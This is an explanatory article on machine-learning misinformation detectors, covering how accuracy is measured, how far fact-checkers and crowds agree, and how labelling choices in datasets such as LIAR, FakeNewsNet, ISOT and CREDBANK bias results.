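# Machine-learning detection of misinformation: accuracy, generalisation and scale

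## What misinformation detectors decide and how accuracy is measured

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person who posts it means to deceive. A misinformation detector is a program that takes a piece of content (a post, a news article, a sentence from a speech) and outputs a judgement or score on whether it is misinformation. Such programs are appealing mostly because there is so much content to check. Xiao and Mayer (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of 248 papers on automated detection, put the number of posts on popular social media platforms at hundreds of thousands a minute.

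Most research on misinformation is recent. Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues (2026), in *False memories to fake news*, counted 118 academic papers from 2011 with "misinformation" in their title, abstract or other metadata, and 3,380 from 2023. In the 1950s the word appeared mainly in medicine and public health, and psychologists later used it for wrong details that enter a witness's memory after the event.

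### What counts as misinformation

Disinformation is misinformation that someone creates or spreads to deceive. Many writers instead reserve "misinformation" for falsehoods that people pass on without malice, so the two terms don't overlap. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026), a review of 409 laws and policies, follows that narrower usage and adds malinformation, which is genuine information used against a person, for instance to harass them. The European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation, quoted in *PCoT* (2025), a paper on automated detection, has a stricter definition that requires content to be verifiably false or misleading, made for money or to deceive, and capable of causing public harm.

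Misinformation researchers also disagree about whether the definition should depend on intent. In *A survey of expert views on misinformation*, 43% of 150 experts chose "false and misleading information" as their definition, and 30% chose the same definition with "spread unintentionally" added. Most counted pseudoscience (85%) and conspiracy theories (79%) as misinformation, and 77% rejected satire. Opinions on clickbait headlines varied by discipline, with 65% of computational scientists but only 22% of political scientists calling them misinformation.

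The broad definition of misinformation, which ignores intent, is the practical one for a detector. A program that receives only the text cannot tell whether a troll invented a false sentence about a vaccine or a worried parent repeated it, because the words are the same. The choice of where to draw the line between misinformation and other content still affects the measurements. Xiao and Mayer cite work by Bozarth and colleagues in which the share of misinformation in one collection of 2016 election news ranged from 2% to 40%, depending on which reference website supplied the verdicts.

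### What a detector judges

Xiao and Mayer sort detection targets into five types. A claim is a single statement with at least a subject, a verb and an object. An article is news-style writing of 100 words or more. An account is everything a platform holds on one user, such as their profile, posts and account age. A network is a set of accounts and the interactions between them. A website is a whole news site, including its text, images and hosting. A social media post can fall under several of these types at once, since it contains a claim, has an author and spreads between accounts.

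A verdict on a whole article, account or publisher is weaker evidence about the truth of any one sentence than a verdict on a single claim. An article labelled "false" may contain one wrong paragraph among ten accurate ones. Account detectors usually look for trolls or bots, and a bot can post accurate weather forecasts. If a detector learns from publisher-level labels, where researchers give each article its outlet's reliability rating, a correct football score on an unreliable site counts as misinformation.

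Claims are the unit closest to what fact-checkers assess, but many can't be judged from their text alone. For *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023), Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues had three annotators read 1,957 statements that professional fact-checkers had rated. The annotators marked 927 as possible to assess from the text, 581 as hard, and 449 (23%) as impossible, either because essential context was missing or because the statement made no checkable claim. For example, a reader can't assess a remark about what "the senator" said without knowing which senator it refers to.

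### Three ways of judging

Professional fact-checkers research claims and publish verdicts with the evidence behind them. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, rates statements on a six-step scale called the Truth-O-Meter: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False (formerly Barely True), False and Pants on Fire. Many researchers train and test their detectors on these ratings. Fact-checking is slow. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) collected PolitiFact's whole archive from 2007 to October 2024 and got 25,224 items, about four a day. Money is also short. Angie Drobnic Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, said at the profession's annual conference in June 2026 that AI-generated summaries and dominant platforms were undercutting fact-checkers' business models (Jacobson, 2026,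 *At GlobalFact, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*).

Crowds are ordinary users who judge content together. The best-known system is Community Notes on X, where users write short notes adding context to posts and other users rate them. A note is marked "Helpful" and shown to everyone only when raters who usually disagree have both approved it. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has replaced its fact-checking partners in the United States with a similar system that publishes about 240 notes a day. Mantzarlis read a month of these notes and found that many offered opinion or unneeded context (*Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, 2026). Crowds and fact-checkers also pick different targets. Of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, only 3.0% carried a note, compared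 with 20.5% on X (Mantzarlis, *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, 2026). Meta is now testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, and its Oversight Board has urged it to keep fact-checkers alongside them (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026).

Some automated detectors judge an item by its wording, some by who spreads it, and some by searching documents for evidence for or against it. Many recent detectors are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can give a verdict on request. A detector can score every post on a platform, which no newsroom can do. Its accuracy nearly always means agreement with labels that people supplied, so a detector with a perfect score has also matched its labellers' mistakes.

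### Training, testing and the threshold

Most detectors learn from labelled examples, which researchers split into three sets. The program learns from the training set by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels. Researchers use the validation set to make choices during development, such as which version to keep. They set the test set aside until the end, and the score on it is the one they should report. *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (2017) introduced LIAR, a widely used collection of about 12,800 PolitiFact statements, with 10,269 for training, 1,284 for validation and 1,283 for testing.

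Detectors are tested on statements kept out of training because a model can memorise its training examples. In *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection*, Hasan, Roy and Nafis (2025) trained nine standard algorithms on LIAR. One of them, XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, correctly labelled 99.9% of the training statements but only 24.9% of the test statements. It had memorised the examples and learnt almost nothing that applied to new ones. Even a good test score may not hold for other sources or years, because the test statements usually come from the same source and years as the training statements.

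A detector often outputs a score, which is turned into a verdict using a chosen cut-off called the decision threshold. Pelrine and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to rate LIAR statements from 0 (definitively false) to 100 (definitively true). With the threshold at 50, the verdicts matched the true/false labels 64.9% of the time. With the threshold at 71, the value that worked best on the validation set, they matched 68.2% of the time. The model and prompt were the same, but the higher threshold worked better because GPT-4's scores ran higher than PolitiFact's verdicts warranted.

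### One detector, eight measures

Suppose 500 of 1,000 items are misinformation and the rest are true. A detector flags 400 of the misinformation items and wrongly flags 50 of the true ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| True items | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

Suppose a detector checks 500 items of misinformation and 500 true items, and flags 400 of the first group and 50 of the second. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, 400 plus 450 out of 1,000, or 85%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are misinformation, 400 out of 450, or 88.9%. Recall is the share of all misinformation that the detector flags, 400 out of 500, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of true items that it flags, 50 out of 500, or 10%.

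Precision and the false positive rate both concern the 50 wrong flags, and people often confuse them, but they have different divisors. Published figures sometimes use yet another divisor. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) use the name "enforcement precision" for the finding that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram. That figure is a share of everything users posted in a quarter, hundreds of billions of items. The matching figure for the example detector is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%, although 11.1% of its flags are wrong. Since a platform removes only a small part of what people post, Meta's figure could be tiny even if a large share of the removals were mistakes.

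Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If a stricter threshold made the same detector flag 300 false items and 15 true ones, precision would rise to 95.2% and the false positive rate would fall to 3%, but recall would drop to 60% and accuracy to 78.5%. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether missing a falsehood or wrongly flagging a post does more harm.

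The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number, twice their product divided by their sum. For the original detector it is 0.84. F1 ignores the true items that a detector correctly leaves unflagged, so a poor detector can get a misleadingly high score. A program that flags all 1,000 items has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives an F1 of 0.67, even though it doesn't distinguish false items from true ones. Macro F1 corrects for this by computing F1 for each class and taking the plain average. With true items as the class of interest, the original detector has a precision of 450 out of 550 and a recall of 450 out of 500, which gives an F1 of 0.86, so its macro F1 is 0.85. The program that flags everything has a macro F1 of 0.33. Some papers instead report weighted F1, in which larger classes count for more.

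The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, uses all four cells of the table. It multiplies the two kinds of right verdict, subtracts the product of the two kinds of wrong verdict, and divides by the square root of the product of the four totals:

(400 × 450 − 50 × 100) / √(450 × 550 × 500 × 500) = 175,000 / 248,747 ≈ 0.70

Guessing gives 0 and perfect classification gives 1. Flagging everything also gets 0, by convention, since the formula then divides by zero.

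AUC, the area under the curve of recall against the false positive rate, evaluates a detector's scores without a threshold. It is the chance that a random false item has a higher suspicion score than a random true one. The example has 500 × 500 = 250,000 such pairs. If the detector gave only flags, it would order 180,000 pairs correctly, get 5,000 backwards and tie on 65,000. Counting each tie as half a correct pair gives an AUC of 0.85. Finer scores could raise or lower that, depending on how well they order the tied pairs.

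The same detector can thus appear in an abstract with 88.9% precision or an MCC of 0.70. Papers report different metrics, and Xiao and Mayer's table of results lists accuracy for some detectors, AUC or F1 for others and average precision for another, so readers cannot rank the detectors by these numbers. Precision, unlike recall, the false positive rate and AUC, also depends on how common misinformation is, and misinformation rarely makes up half of the posts in a real stream.

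### Why six labels give lower scores than two

Researchers who use PolitiFact's ratings either keep all six or merge them into two, usually by grouping True, Mostly True and Half True together and the remaining three together. Hasan and colleagues tested the same nine algorithms on the same statements both ways. The best weighted F1 was about 0.32 with six labels and 0.64 with two. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier that separates classes by the widest possible gap, classified 25.3% of statements correctly with six labels and 62.4% with two.

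Accuracy is lower with six labels than with two partly because guesses are less likely to be right. A coin toss is right half the time on a two-way question, but *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* reports that always guessing the most common of LIAR's six labels is right only about 21% of the time. The neural network in that paper reached 27% from the text alone. Near misses account for much of the remaining difference, because they count as errors on six labels but often not on two. On six labels, a detector that always answered one step too harshly would get only the Pants on Fire statements right, since no label is harsher. On two labels, it would get everything right except the Half True statements, which it would move from the true side to the false side.

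Language models also do worse with more than two labels. DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Hoes and colleagues in which GPT-3 correctly classified nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims using two labels. On the full scale, its accuracy ranged from 10% for claims rated True to 47% for those rated Mostly True. Xiao and Mayer found a sharp drop in performance with more than two classes in papers that tested both. Comparing detectors therefore requires knowing how many labels each one used, and headline figures are usually for two.

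### High scores, human moderators

Among the papers in their survey that report performance, Xiao and Mayer found that about 70% claim more than 80% accuracy on at least one task, and some claim close to 100%. The example detector's 85% is in line with these results. Yet in the same survey, published in August 2025, they wrote that platforms' own moderation "remain[s] heavily manual", driven by user reports and human moderators, which suggests that the problem is further from solved than the reported accuracies imply.

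Platforms have automated a good deal since then. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI and rely less on outside vendors for content enforcement, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of its review requests, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). Meta says the models make 13% fewer errors than its human reviewers. Those figures cover content moderation in general, from nudity to scams, which involves deciding whether a post breaks a rule. Meta still relies on its users in the United States, and on fact-checkers in much of the rest of the world, to decide whether a claim is true.

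## How far fact-checkers agree, and how close crowds come to them

A detector's score depends on how reliable its labellers are. Researchers have measured this by comparing several fact-checkers' verdicts on the same material with one another and with those of ordinary readers.

### From claim to verdict

Fact-checkers in different countries work in similar ways. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten of them from five continents for *Show Me the Work* and divided the job into four steps: choosing a claim, searching for evidence, deciding on a verdict and writing it up.

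Fact-checkers find many claims in trending posts and receive others through tiplines, where the public can forward messages from private apps such as WhatsApp. Editors then pick the claims worth checking. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, gives priority to those that could do most harm, such as claims that many people have shared or that a party's candidates keep repeating, according to its *How we fact check*.

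The researcher then works out what the claim implies, since a correct figure can support a misleading point. Full Fact usually asks whoever made the claim for their source, and aims to find at least two sources on the central point. Fact-checkers prefer primary sources, such as court documents, official statistics or the original video. A Ukrainian journalist told Warren and colleagues that she avoids citing news articles because they add interpretation. If published sources don't settle the question, fact-checkers call officials or academics.

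At PolitiFact, the reporter who did the research proposes one of six ratings and agrees on it with an editor. Two more editors then join them, and the three editors vote. They discuss whether the statement is literally true, whether it has another reading, whether the speaker proved it, and how PolitiFact rated similar statements before. Two votes decide the rating, according to WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings* (2019), so the editors may have disagreed about a published rating. The burden of proof is on the speaker, and editors go by what was known when the speaker made the statement, so a rating partly reflects what the speaker could show at the time.

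Some organisations, including Full Fact, write a sentence or more instead of choosing a label. A Polish fact-checker told Warren and colleagues that labels "make reality much simpler than it is". Several interviewees struggled to explain how they reached a final verdict and mentioned instinct or experience.

### Time, output and coverage

Research on one claim can take hours, days or longer, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How does PolitiFact Georgia’s Truth-O-Meter work?*. Fact-checkers compensate by working on several claims at once. On a typical day, a journalist at Full Fact may be writing as many as five checks, each of which goes back and forth with a reviewer and then a subeditor, according to Full Fact's *From deepfakes to conspiracy theories*.

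AFP told the International Fact-Checking Network in January 2021 that it had nearly 100 full-time journalists on its fact-checking team, a third of them editors. It published more than 8,500 fact-checking stories that year, according to the network's *AFP fact checking* (2022). That is about 85 per person, or one every two to three working days. The true rate is lower if the total includes translations, since AFP was publishing in 24 languages.

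Few fact-checking organisations are as large as AFP. Of the 141 that answered the survey for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time staff, and 38.3% had cut staff during the year. Ryan's *2026 census* (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide in June 2026. Ten projects opened during 2025 and more than 30 stopped.

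Such small teams miss many rumours. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, searched Google for fact-checks of 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours that spread on X around the 2022 US midterm elections, and found checks for 63 (47%). The median check appeared four days after the rumour did, and on average 79% of the posts spreading a rumour had already gone out by then. *Can online attention signals help fact-checkers fact-check?* (2021) reports a lower figure for claims from 2020, with the first check coming on average after 35% of the online attention a claim would ever receive.

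Fact-checkers covered all nine rumours about statistically improbable results but only six of the 32 about people being prevented from voting. They checked 52% of right-leaning rumours and 21% of left-leaning ones, but the gap narrowed when Wack and colleagues accounted for the type of claim.

### Three fact-checkers and 207 articles

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, measured how much professional fact-checkers agree on the kind of article a platform might send them. Facebook supplied 796 links. Its systems had favoured articles that were about civic or health topics, looked likely to be false, or were spreading widely. The researchers dropped 299 whose headline and opening sentence made no factual claim, along with 34 dead links, and drew 207 at random from the rest.

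Three freelance fact-checkers, with more than 2,000 logged hours of such work between them, first tried the task on 20 of the articles, with up to 30 minutes for each. They and the researchers then discussed the larger disagreements among the three. The fact-checkers worked alone on the remaining articles, reading each in full and researching its central claim. They labelled every article true, misleading, false or "not sure", and scored it from one to seven on seven questions, such as how accurate, reliable and unbiased it was. The average of those seven scores is the article's accuracy rating.

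The accuracy ratings of two fact-checkers had an average correlation of 0.62, where 1 means their ratings rose and fell together perfectly and 0 means they were unrelated. The correlation was 0.69 on the 98 non-political articles and 0.56 on the 109 political ones.

All three fact-checkers chose the same label for 49.3% of articles, two of the three did for 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. When only two agree, one of the three possible pairs matches, so a pair of fact-checkers agreed on average on about 49.3 + 42.0/3 = 63.3% of articles. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters after correcting for chance, was 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 41% of articles, since (63.3 − 41)/(100 − 41) is about 0.38.

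Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since discussions after the trial revealed "real, reasoned disagreements, rather than misunderstandings or sloppiness". Four professional journalists who later rated the same articles had an average correlation of 0.67 with one another. The average ratings of the two panels correlated at 0.81, higher than for a typical pair of individuals, because averaging cancels out some of each person's quirks.

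### When two organisations check the same claim

Published fact-checks agree more often. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (2023) compared 11,639 checks by Snopes, an American fact-checking site, with 10,710 by PolitiFact, all from 2016 to August 2022. Software that could match differently worded claims found a PolitiFact counterpart for 749 of the Snopes claims, about 6%. The two sites had given the same rating to 521 of those, or 69.6%.

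The researchers then read the other 228 pairs. In 98, the two rating scales didn't match, because Snopes has extra categories such as "Miscaptioned" and "Satire". In 59, the sites had focused on different parts of the claim. For instance, both found that members of Congress had not received a 21% pay rise, but Snopes rated the claim False and PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up. In another 57, the sites had checked different claims. In 13, Snopes had found a claim unproven and PolitiFact had reached a verdict. That left one real conflict, over whether "anyone" in a 2014 newspaper column on voter fraud meant immigrants or all Americans.

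The count of one conflict in 749 is generous because it treats False and Mostly False as agreement. That suits a reader who only wants to know whether to believe a claim, but a detector tested on all six PolitiFact labels is marked wrong for every such difference. The sites gave identical ratings in 75% of pairs, excluding the 57 mismatched ones. The claims were probably also easier to rate than the articles given to Allen's fact-checkers. Both sites had chosen to check the claims, which favours prominent ones with findable evidence, whereas Facebook's systems chose the articles.

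Other comparisons also find that fact-checkers agree more on clear cases than on those in the middle of the scale. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, compared The Washington Post's and PolitiFact's checks of Donald Trump's statements and found nearly complete agreement on whether a statement was true or false but only moderate agreement on how deceptive it was. Lim (2018) found that the same two organisations, checking the 2016 presidential candidates, agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but less often on ambiguous statements.

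### The measurement ceiling

If fact-checkers disagree, some of their labels must be wrong, and a detector that is always right will lose marks on those. A simple model shows how many. Suppose two fact-checkers answer the same true/false questions, each is right with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right, which has probability q², or both wrong, which has probability (1 − q)². The rate of agreement A is therefore

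A = q² + (1 − q)², which gives q = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

If two equally accurate fact-checkers make independent errors and agree on 80% of true-or-false questions, the probability q that each is right on a given question is (1 + √0.6)/2, or about 0.89. A perfect detector graded against one of them would score about 89%, which is the measurement ceiling.

The ceiling also narrows the measured gaps between detectors. A detector that is right 90% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the fact-checker's, would score 0.9 × 0.887 + 0.1 × 0.113, or 81%. A perfect detector would score 88.7%, so a ten-point difference in accuracy would be measured as less than eight. Grading against the majority verdict of three fact-checkers instead of one would raise the ceiling to about 96%.

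The model's weak point is its assumption that fact-checkers make mistakes independently. This can be tested with Allen's data, because three fact-checkers chose among four labels and the model predicts how often all three, only two or none of them agree. If every fact-checker picks the right label with the same probability and spreads mistakes evenly over the other three labels, a probability of 0.79 reproduces the 63.3% agreement between pairs. The table compares this model's predictions for the 207 articles with the actual counts. It also includes a second model, in which all three fact-checkers make the same mistake on 10% of articles and are independent on the rest.

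| | All three agree | Two agree | All differ | Score of a perfect detector against one fact-checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real counts | 102 | 87 | 18 | unknown |
| Independent mistakes | 101 | 91 | 15 | 79% |
| Same mistake on 10% of articles | 102 | 88 | 17 | 68% |

The test does not reject the model in which fact-checkers make mistakes independently, but it is too weak to rule out the one in which they share mistakes, which lowers the ceiling by 11 points. Agreement looks the same whether fact-checkers are right together or wrong together. Any positive correlation between their mistakes lowers the ceiling, so the 89% in the first example is a best case.

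Several things suggest that such links exist. Articles differ in difficulty, as the lower agreement on political news shows, and hard articles lead several people to make mistakes at once. Fact-checkers also draw on one another's work. One interviewee in *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023) said the team first looks for an earlier fact-check, and a news editor described going back to experts from previous stories. In one of the 13 pairs where Snopes had found a claim unproven, PolitiFact's article cited the Snopes check published three days earlier. Among Allen's three freelancers, the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.53 to 0.81 and averaged 0.62, so two of them agreed closely and both agreed much less with the third. Perhaps the third was less reliable, or the other two shared the same habits.

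A detector can also beat the ceiling without being more accurate. If it is trained and tested on one organisation's labels, it can learn that organisation's habits, including its mistakes. Some items may have no single right answer, because two careful people can agree on every fact in an article and still differ over whether to call it misleading or false.

### What a crowd can do with a headline

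The argument for crowds is that averaging many readers' judgements of a headline cancels the mistakes that differ from reader to reader. If readers' individual errors have variance σ² and all readers share an error b, the expected squared error of an average of k readers is b² + σ²/k. Going from one reader to ten removes nine-tenths of the individual part and none of the shared part. Members of a party share its partisan bias, so a crowd with equal numbers from each party should cancel much of it. A balanced crowd might also persuade people who distrust professional fact-checkers. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of Republicans, and half of all Americans, thought fact-checkers were biased.

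In February 2020, Allen and colleagues recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each rated 20 of the 207 articles, answering the same questions as the fact-checkers, but saw only the headline and opening sentence and did no research. Half also saw the publisher's web address. Each rating took 36 seconds on average. To find out how many people a crowd needs, they repeatedly drew random groups of 2 to 26 raters per article, with equal numbers leaning Democratic and Republican, and compared each group's average with the average of the three fact-checkers.

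The ratings of a crowd of 8 who saw the source had a correlation of 0.58 with those of fact-checkers, compared with 0.57 for a crowd of 12 who didn't see it. Neither was significantly below the correlation of 0.62 between fact-checkers. For a crowd of 22 who saw the source, the correlation was 0.66. Allen and colleagues conclude from this that a small crowd can match fact-checkers who researched the full article.

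That comparison makes the crowd look somewhat better than it is. The 0.62 is the correlation between two single fact-checkers, while the crowd's figures are correlations with the average of three, which is less noisy. If the fact-checkers' ratings are about equally spread out, a fourth fact-checker of the same quality would correlate with that average at about 0.62/√((1 + 2 × 0.62)/3), or 0.72, a little higher than the crowd of 22. The crowd's result is still impressive for people who spent half a minute on a headline, but it is safer to describe it as close to one fact-checker than as equal to one.

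The researchers counted an article as true if that was the fact-checkers' most common label, and as not true otherwise. A crowd of 26 had an AUC (here the chance of rating a random true article above a random untrue one) of 0.86 when shown the source and 0.83 when not. The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.92 on the 102 articles where the fact-checkers were unanimous, and between 0.74 and 0.78 on the other 105. With the source shown, accuracy was 82.6% on the unanimous articles and 74.2% on the disputed ones. Part of that gap arises because a two-to-one verdict is more likely to be wrong than a unanimous one, and a crowd that judges the article correctly is then scored as wrong.

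The choice of articles also mattered. The crowd did substantially better when the researchers repeated the analysis on hand-picked headlines from an earlier experiment. Hand-picked test sets can therefore make both human and automated judges look more accurate than they are.

At about $0.15 a minute, ten 36-second ratings of an article cost roughly $0.90. A crowd of 26, the size that achieved the AUC of 0.86, would cost about $2.30. These figures exclude the cost of recruiting raters, screening out inattentive ones and running the system.

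### Where the wisdom of crowds runs out

Democrats, people who knew more about politics, and people who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking agreed more with the fact-checkers. But a crowd made up only of the better half on any of these measures did not do significantly better than a mixed crowd of 26, because the weaker raters' mistakes mostly cancelled out. Choosing raters this way did roughly halve the number of people needed to reach the level of agreement between fact-checkers, which would matter to a platform paying for ratings.

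Averaging can't remove a mistake that most people share. Allen and colleagues warn that their method suits American politics, where two parties of similar size offset each other, and that elsewhere a majority could rate falsehoods about a minority as true. They also expect that results might differ, for both crowds and professionals, when facts are changing quickly, as in the early months of COVID-19. Their raters were not representative of the country, and they could not audit how Facebook chose the articles. One author, Jennifer Allen, used to work at Facebook and still had a financial interest in the company, according to MIT News' *Study*.

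Asking a crowd to do research doesn't necessarily make it more reliable. *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020) describes an experiment in which crowdworkers and volunteers checked claims themselves. Some gave verdicts with no evidence, such as declaring a claim impossible "because the government cannot enforce". How hard participants found a claim had little relation to whether they judged it correctly. Running such projects also takes staff. Mantzarlis, who worked on one called FactcheckEU, told the European Journalism Observatory that using the crowd had required more people than the team expected, at least for each individual check.

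Later work has largely supported the main result. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods* summarises a 2024 article by Martel and colleagues, which concluded that the judgements of crowds as small as 20 correlate with those of professionals. Three of the 2021 study's four authors, Allen, Pennycook and Rand, also co-wrote the article, so it is not independent confirmation. The article also warns that when people can choose what to rate, groups may organise to mark down content they dislike, and people are drawn to posts that already have a lot of attention, which leaves the rest unrated.

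The 2021 experiment avoided both problems because the researchers paid the raters and assigned the articles at random. The researchers said the result might not carry over to an open system such as Twitter's Birdwatch, later renamed Community Notes. One of them, David Rand, was less worried that zealots would flood such a system than that too few people would bother to take part.

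## How training examples are collected and labelled

Disagreement among fact-checkers limits how accurate any one label can be. A detector's training data also depends on which items researchers collect and how much text they label with a single verdict.

### Claims, articles and publishers

*Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) distinguishes three levels of labelling. At the claim level, an expert checks one statement on its own. At the article level, an expert gives one verdict on a whole document. At the publisher level, a rating organisation judges an outlet on its record, and researchers apply that rating to everything the outlet publishes.

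Rating whole publishers takes less work per article than checking each article. Before the 2016 US election, five BuzzFeed journalists checked seven days of Facebook posts by nine news outlets, claim by claim, and produced 1,627 labelled articles, according to *FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018). Verhoeven and colleagues' dataset, misinfo-general, has 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers and labels them by publisher, so one rating covers about 8,600 articles on average.

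Claim labels are the most exact, but other collections besides LIAR also contain many claims that lack the context needed to judge them. For *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024), eight experts read 1,230 claims from 29 datasets. Each expert judged at least half of the claims they read impossible to assess without looking up more information. Paragraphs were easier to assess because they contain more context.

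Many researchers use fact-checkers' verdicts on individual items for the false class, but fill the true class with articles from a few mainstream outlets without checking each article.

### Four much-used datasets

Four datasets from 2015 to 2018 serve as examples. *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* introduced LIAR, and Shu and colleagues created FakeNewsNet. The ISOT research lab at the University of Victoria in Canada compiled the ISOT dataset. For *CREDBANK*, Mitra and Gilbert (2015) paid crowd workers to rate events on Twitter, now X.

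| Dataset | Contents | Period | Size | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR | Short political statements | Mostly 2007–2016 | 12,836 statements | Six, from Pants on Fire to True |
| FakeNewsNet, political part | News articles | Released 2018 | 432 fake, 624 real | Two |
| FakeNewsNet, celebrity part | Entertainment articles | Released 2018 | 5,323 fake, 16,817 real | Two |
| ISOT | News articles | Mostly 2016–2017 | 23,481 fake, 21,417 true | Two |
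| CREDBANK | Tweets about 1,049 events | 96 days from late 2014 | 60 million tweets | Five, from −2 to +2 |

William Yang Wang built LIAR by downloading statements that PolitiFact had already rated, along with details such as the speaker's party and job. He also included PolitiFact's Flip-O-Meter ratings, which record whether a politician has changed position, converting "full flop" to False and "no flip" to True. An accurate statement of a politician's new position can therefore be labelled False. To check the labels, Wang read a sample of PolitiFact's reports and agreed with their verdicts at a kappa of 0.82, which is high, though agreeing with a finished report is easier than researching the claim independently.

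The LIAR dataset also lists counts of each speaker's statements by truthfulness rating, and these counts include the statement being classified. Unless researchers subtract that statement, the detector receives information about its correct label.

For the political part of FakeNewsNet, Shu and colleagues took the articles behind PolitiFact's verdicts and applied each verdict to the whole article. When an original page had disappeared, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, or used Google to find the article most closely related to the story. PolitiFact may therefore never have read some of the labelled articles.

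Shu and colleagues took their fake celebrity stories from GossipCop, a now-defunct site that scored entertainment stories from 0 (fake) to 10 (real). Almost 90% of its stories scored below 5, because the site existed mainly to expose fakes. These became the fake class, and every real article came from one outlet, E! Online. GossipCop's headlines denied the rumours, as in "Jennifer Aniston NOT Wearing Brad Pitts Engagement Ring, Despite Report", so software deleted the denial and searched for the remaining words to find the original stories. Because the two classes were collected differently, 99.7% of the real articles have images, compared with 31% of the fake ones. A detector that receives images could do well just by checking whether an article has one.

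The ISOT dataset labels articles by publisher, and the articles' text can reveal the label. Its true articles all come from the news agency Reuters, and its fake ones come from websites that PolitiFact or Wikipedia had flagged as unreliable. According to a dataset page on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, 21,247 of the true articles open with a city name followed by "(Reuters)". If no fake article opens that way, a program that checks only for this opening would classify 99.6% of ISOT correctly. Among the fake articles, 733 open with "21st Century Wire says". *FakeSwarm* (2023) describes removing such source markers before training. The paper treats the subject field as no help in telling fake news from real, but the categories it lists for the two classes have no names in common, so a detector given that field could use it to identify the class.

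Mitra and Gilbert objected to collections that start from known rumours, because the researcher has then decided in advance what a rumour looks like. They collected more than a billion tweets, a 1% sample of the world's total, and used software to group each million into 50 topics. Ten workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at each topic, and Mitra and Gilbert kept it if at least six agreed that it concerned a real event, which left 1,049 of 46,850 topics. Within hours of each event's appearance on Twitter, workers gave it 30 further ratings, from −2 (certainly inaccurate) to +2 (certainly accurate). Mitra and Gilbert chose 30 after a trial with 50 events, in which the crowd's average rating moved closer to that of three university librarians as the crowd grew to about 30, then levelled off.

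Because of this open-ended sampling, CREDBANK contains hardly any events that raters agreed were false. For 1,000 of the events, at least half the raters chose "certainly accurate", and the other 49 had no majority for any rating. Mitra and Gilbert report that 23.46% of events were not seen as credible, but this counts every event for which fewer than 70% of raters chose "certainly accurate", so it measures doubt more than falsehood. The ratings also apply to events, not tweets. For example, tweets that spread a rumour that a Baylor University football player had died after a hit would have the same rating as tweets that denied it.

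### How the choices bias the examples

Datasets differ partly because they define misinformation differently. The University of Washington's *Fact Checking* page offers a 2017 collection of unreliable news that includes hoaxes, propaganda and 14,985 satirical articles, 95% of them from The Onion. FakeNewsCorpus, a smaller collection in Verhoeven and colleagues' survey, explicitly excludes satire, as most experts would. A detector trained on the Washington articles will therefore learn to flag satire, which a detector trained on FakeNewsCorpus will not have seen in training.

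The Onion's share also shows how few publishers a class may come from. QProp, a collection of propaganda and ordinary news, draws on 104 sources, but only ten of them are propagandist. A detector trained on so few outlets can take the shortcut of recognising their house styles, which fails on unfamiliar publishers. Collection methods can create other shortcuts. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) examined an Urdu dataset whose real items came from news websites and whose fake ones came from fact-checking sites and social media captions. The fake items average 117 words and the real ones 35, so length alone is a strong clue.

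Thibault and colleagues tested whether common words alone could predict the label by training a simple classifier on the 40 most frequent words in each dataset, after removing words like "the". They flagged 12 datasets, including ISOT, in which those words predicted the label suspiciously well. In TruthSeeker2023, a collection of tweets, nearly every tweet that mentions a politician is labelled false. Only the tweets that mention Trump have more varied labels.

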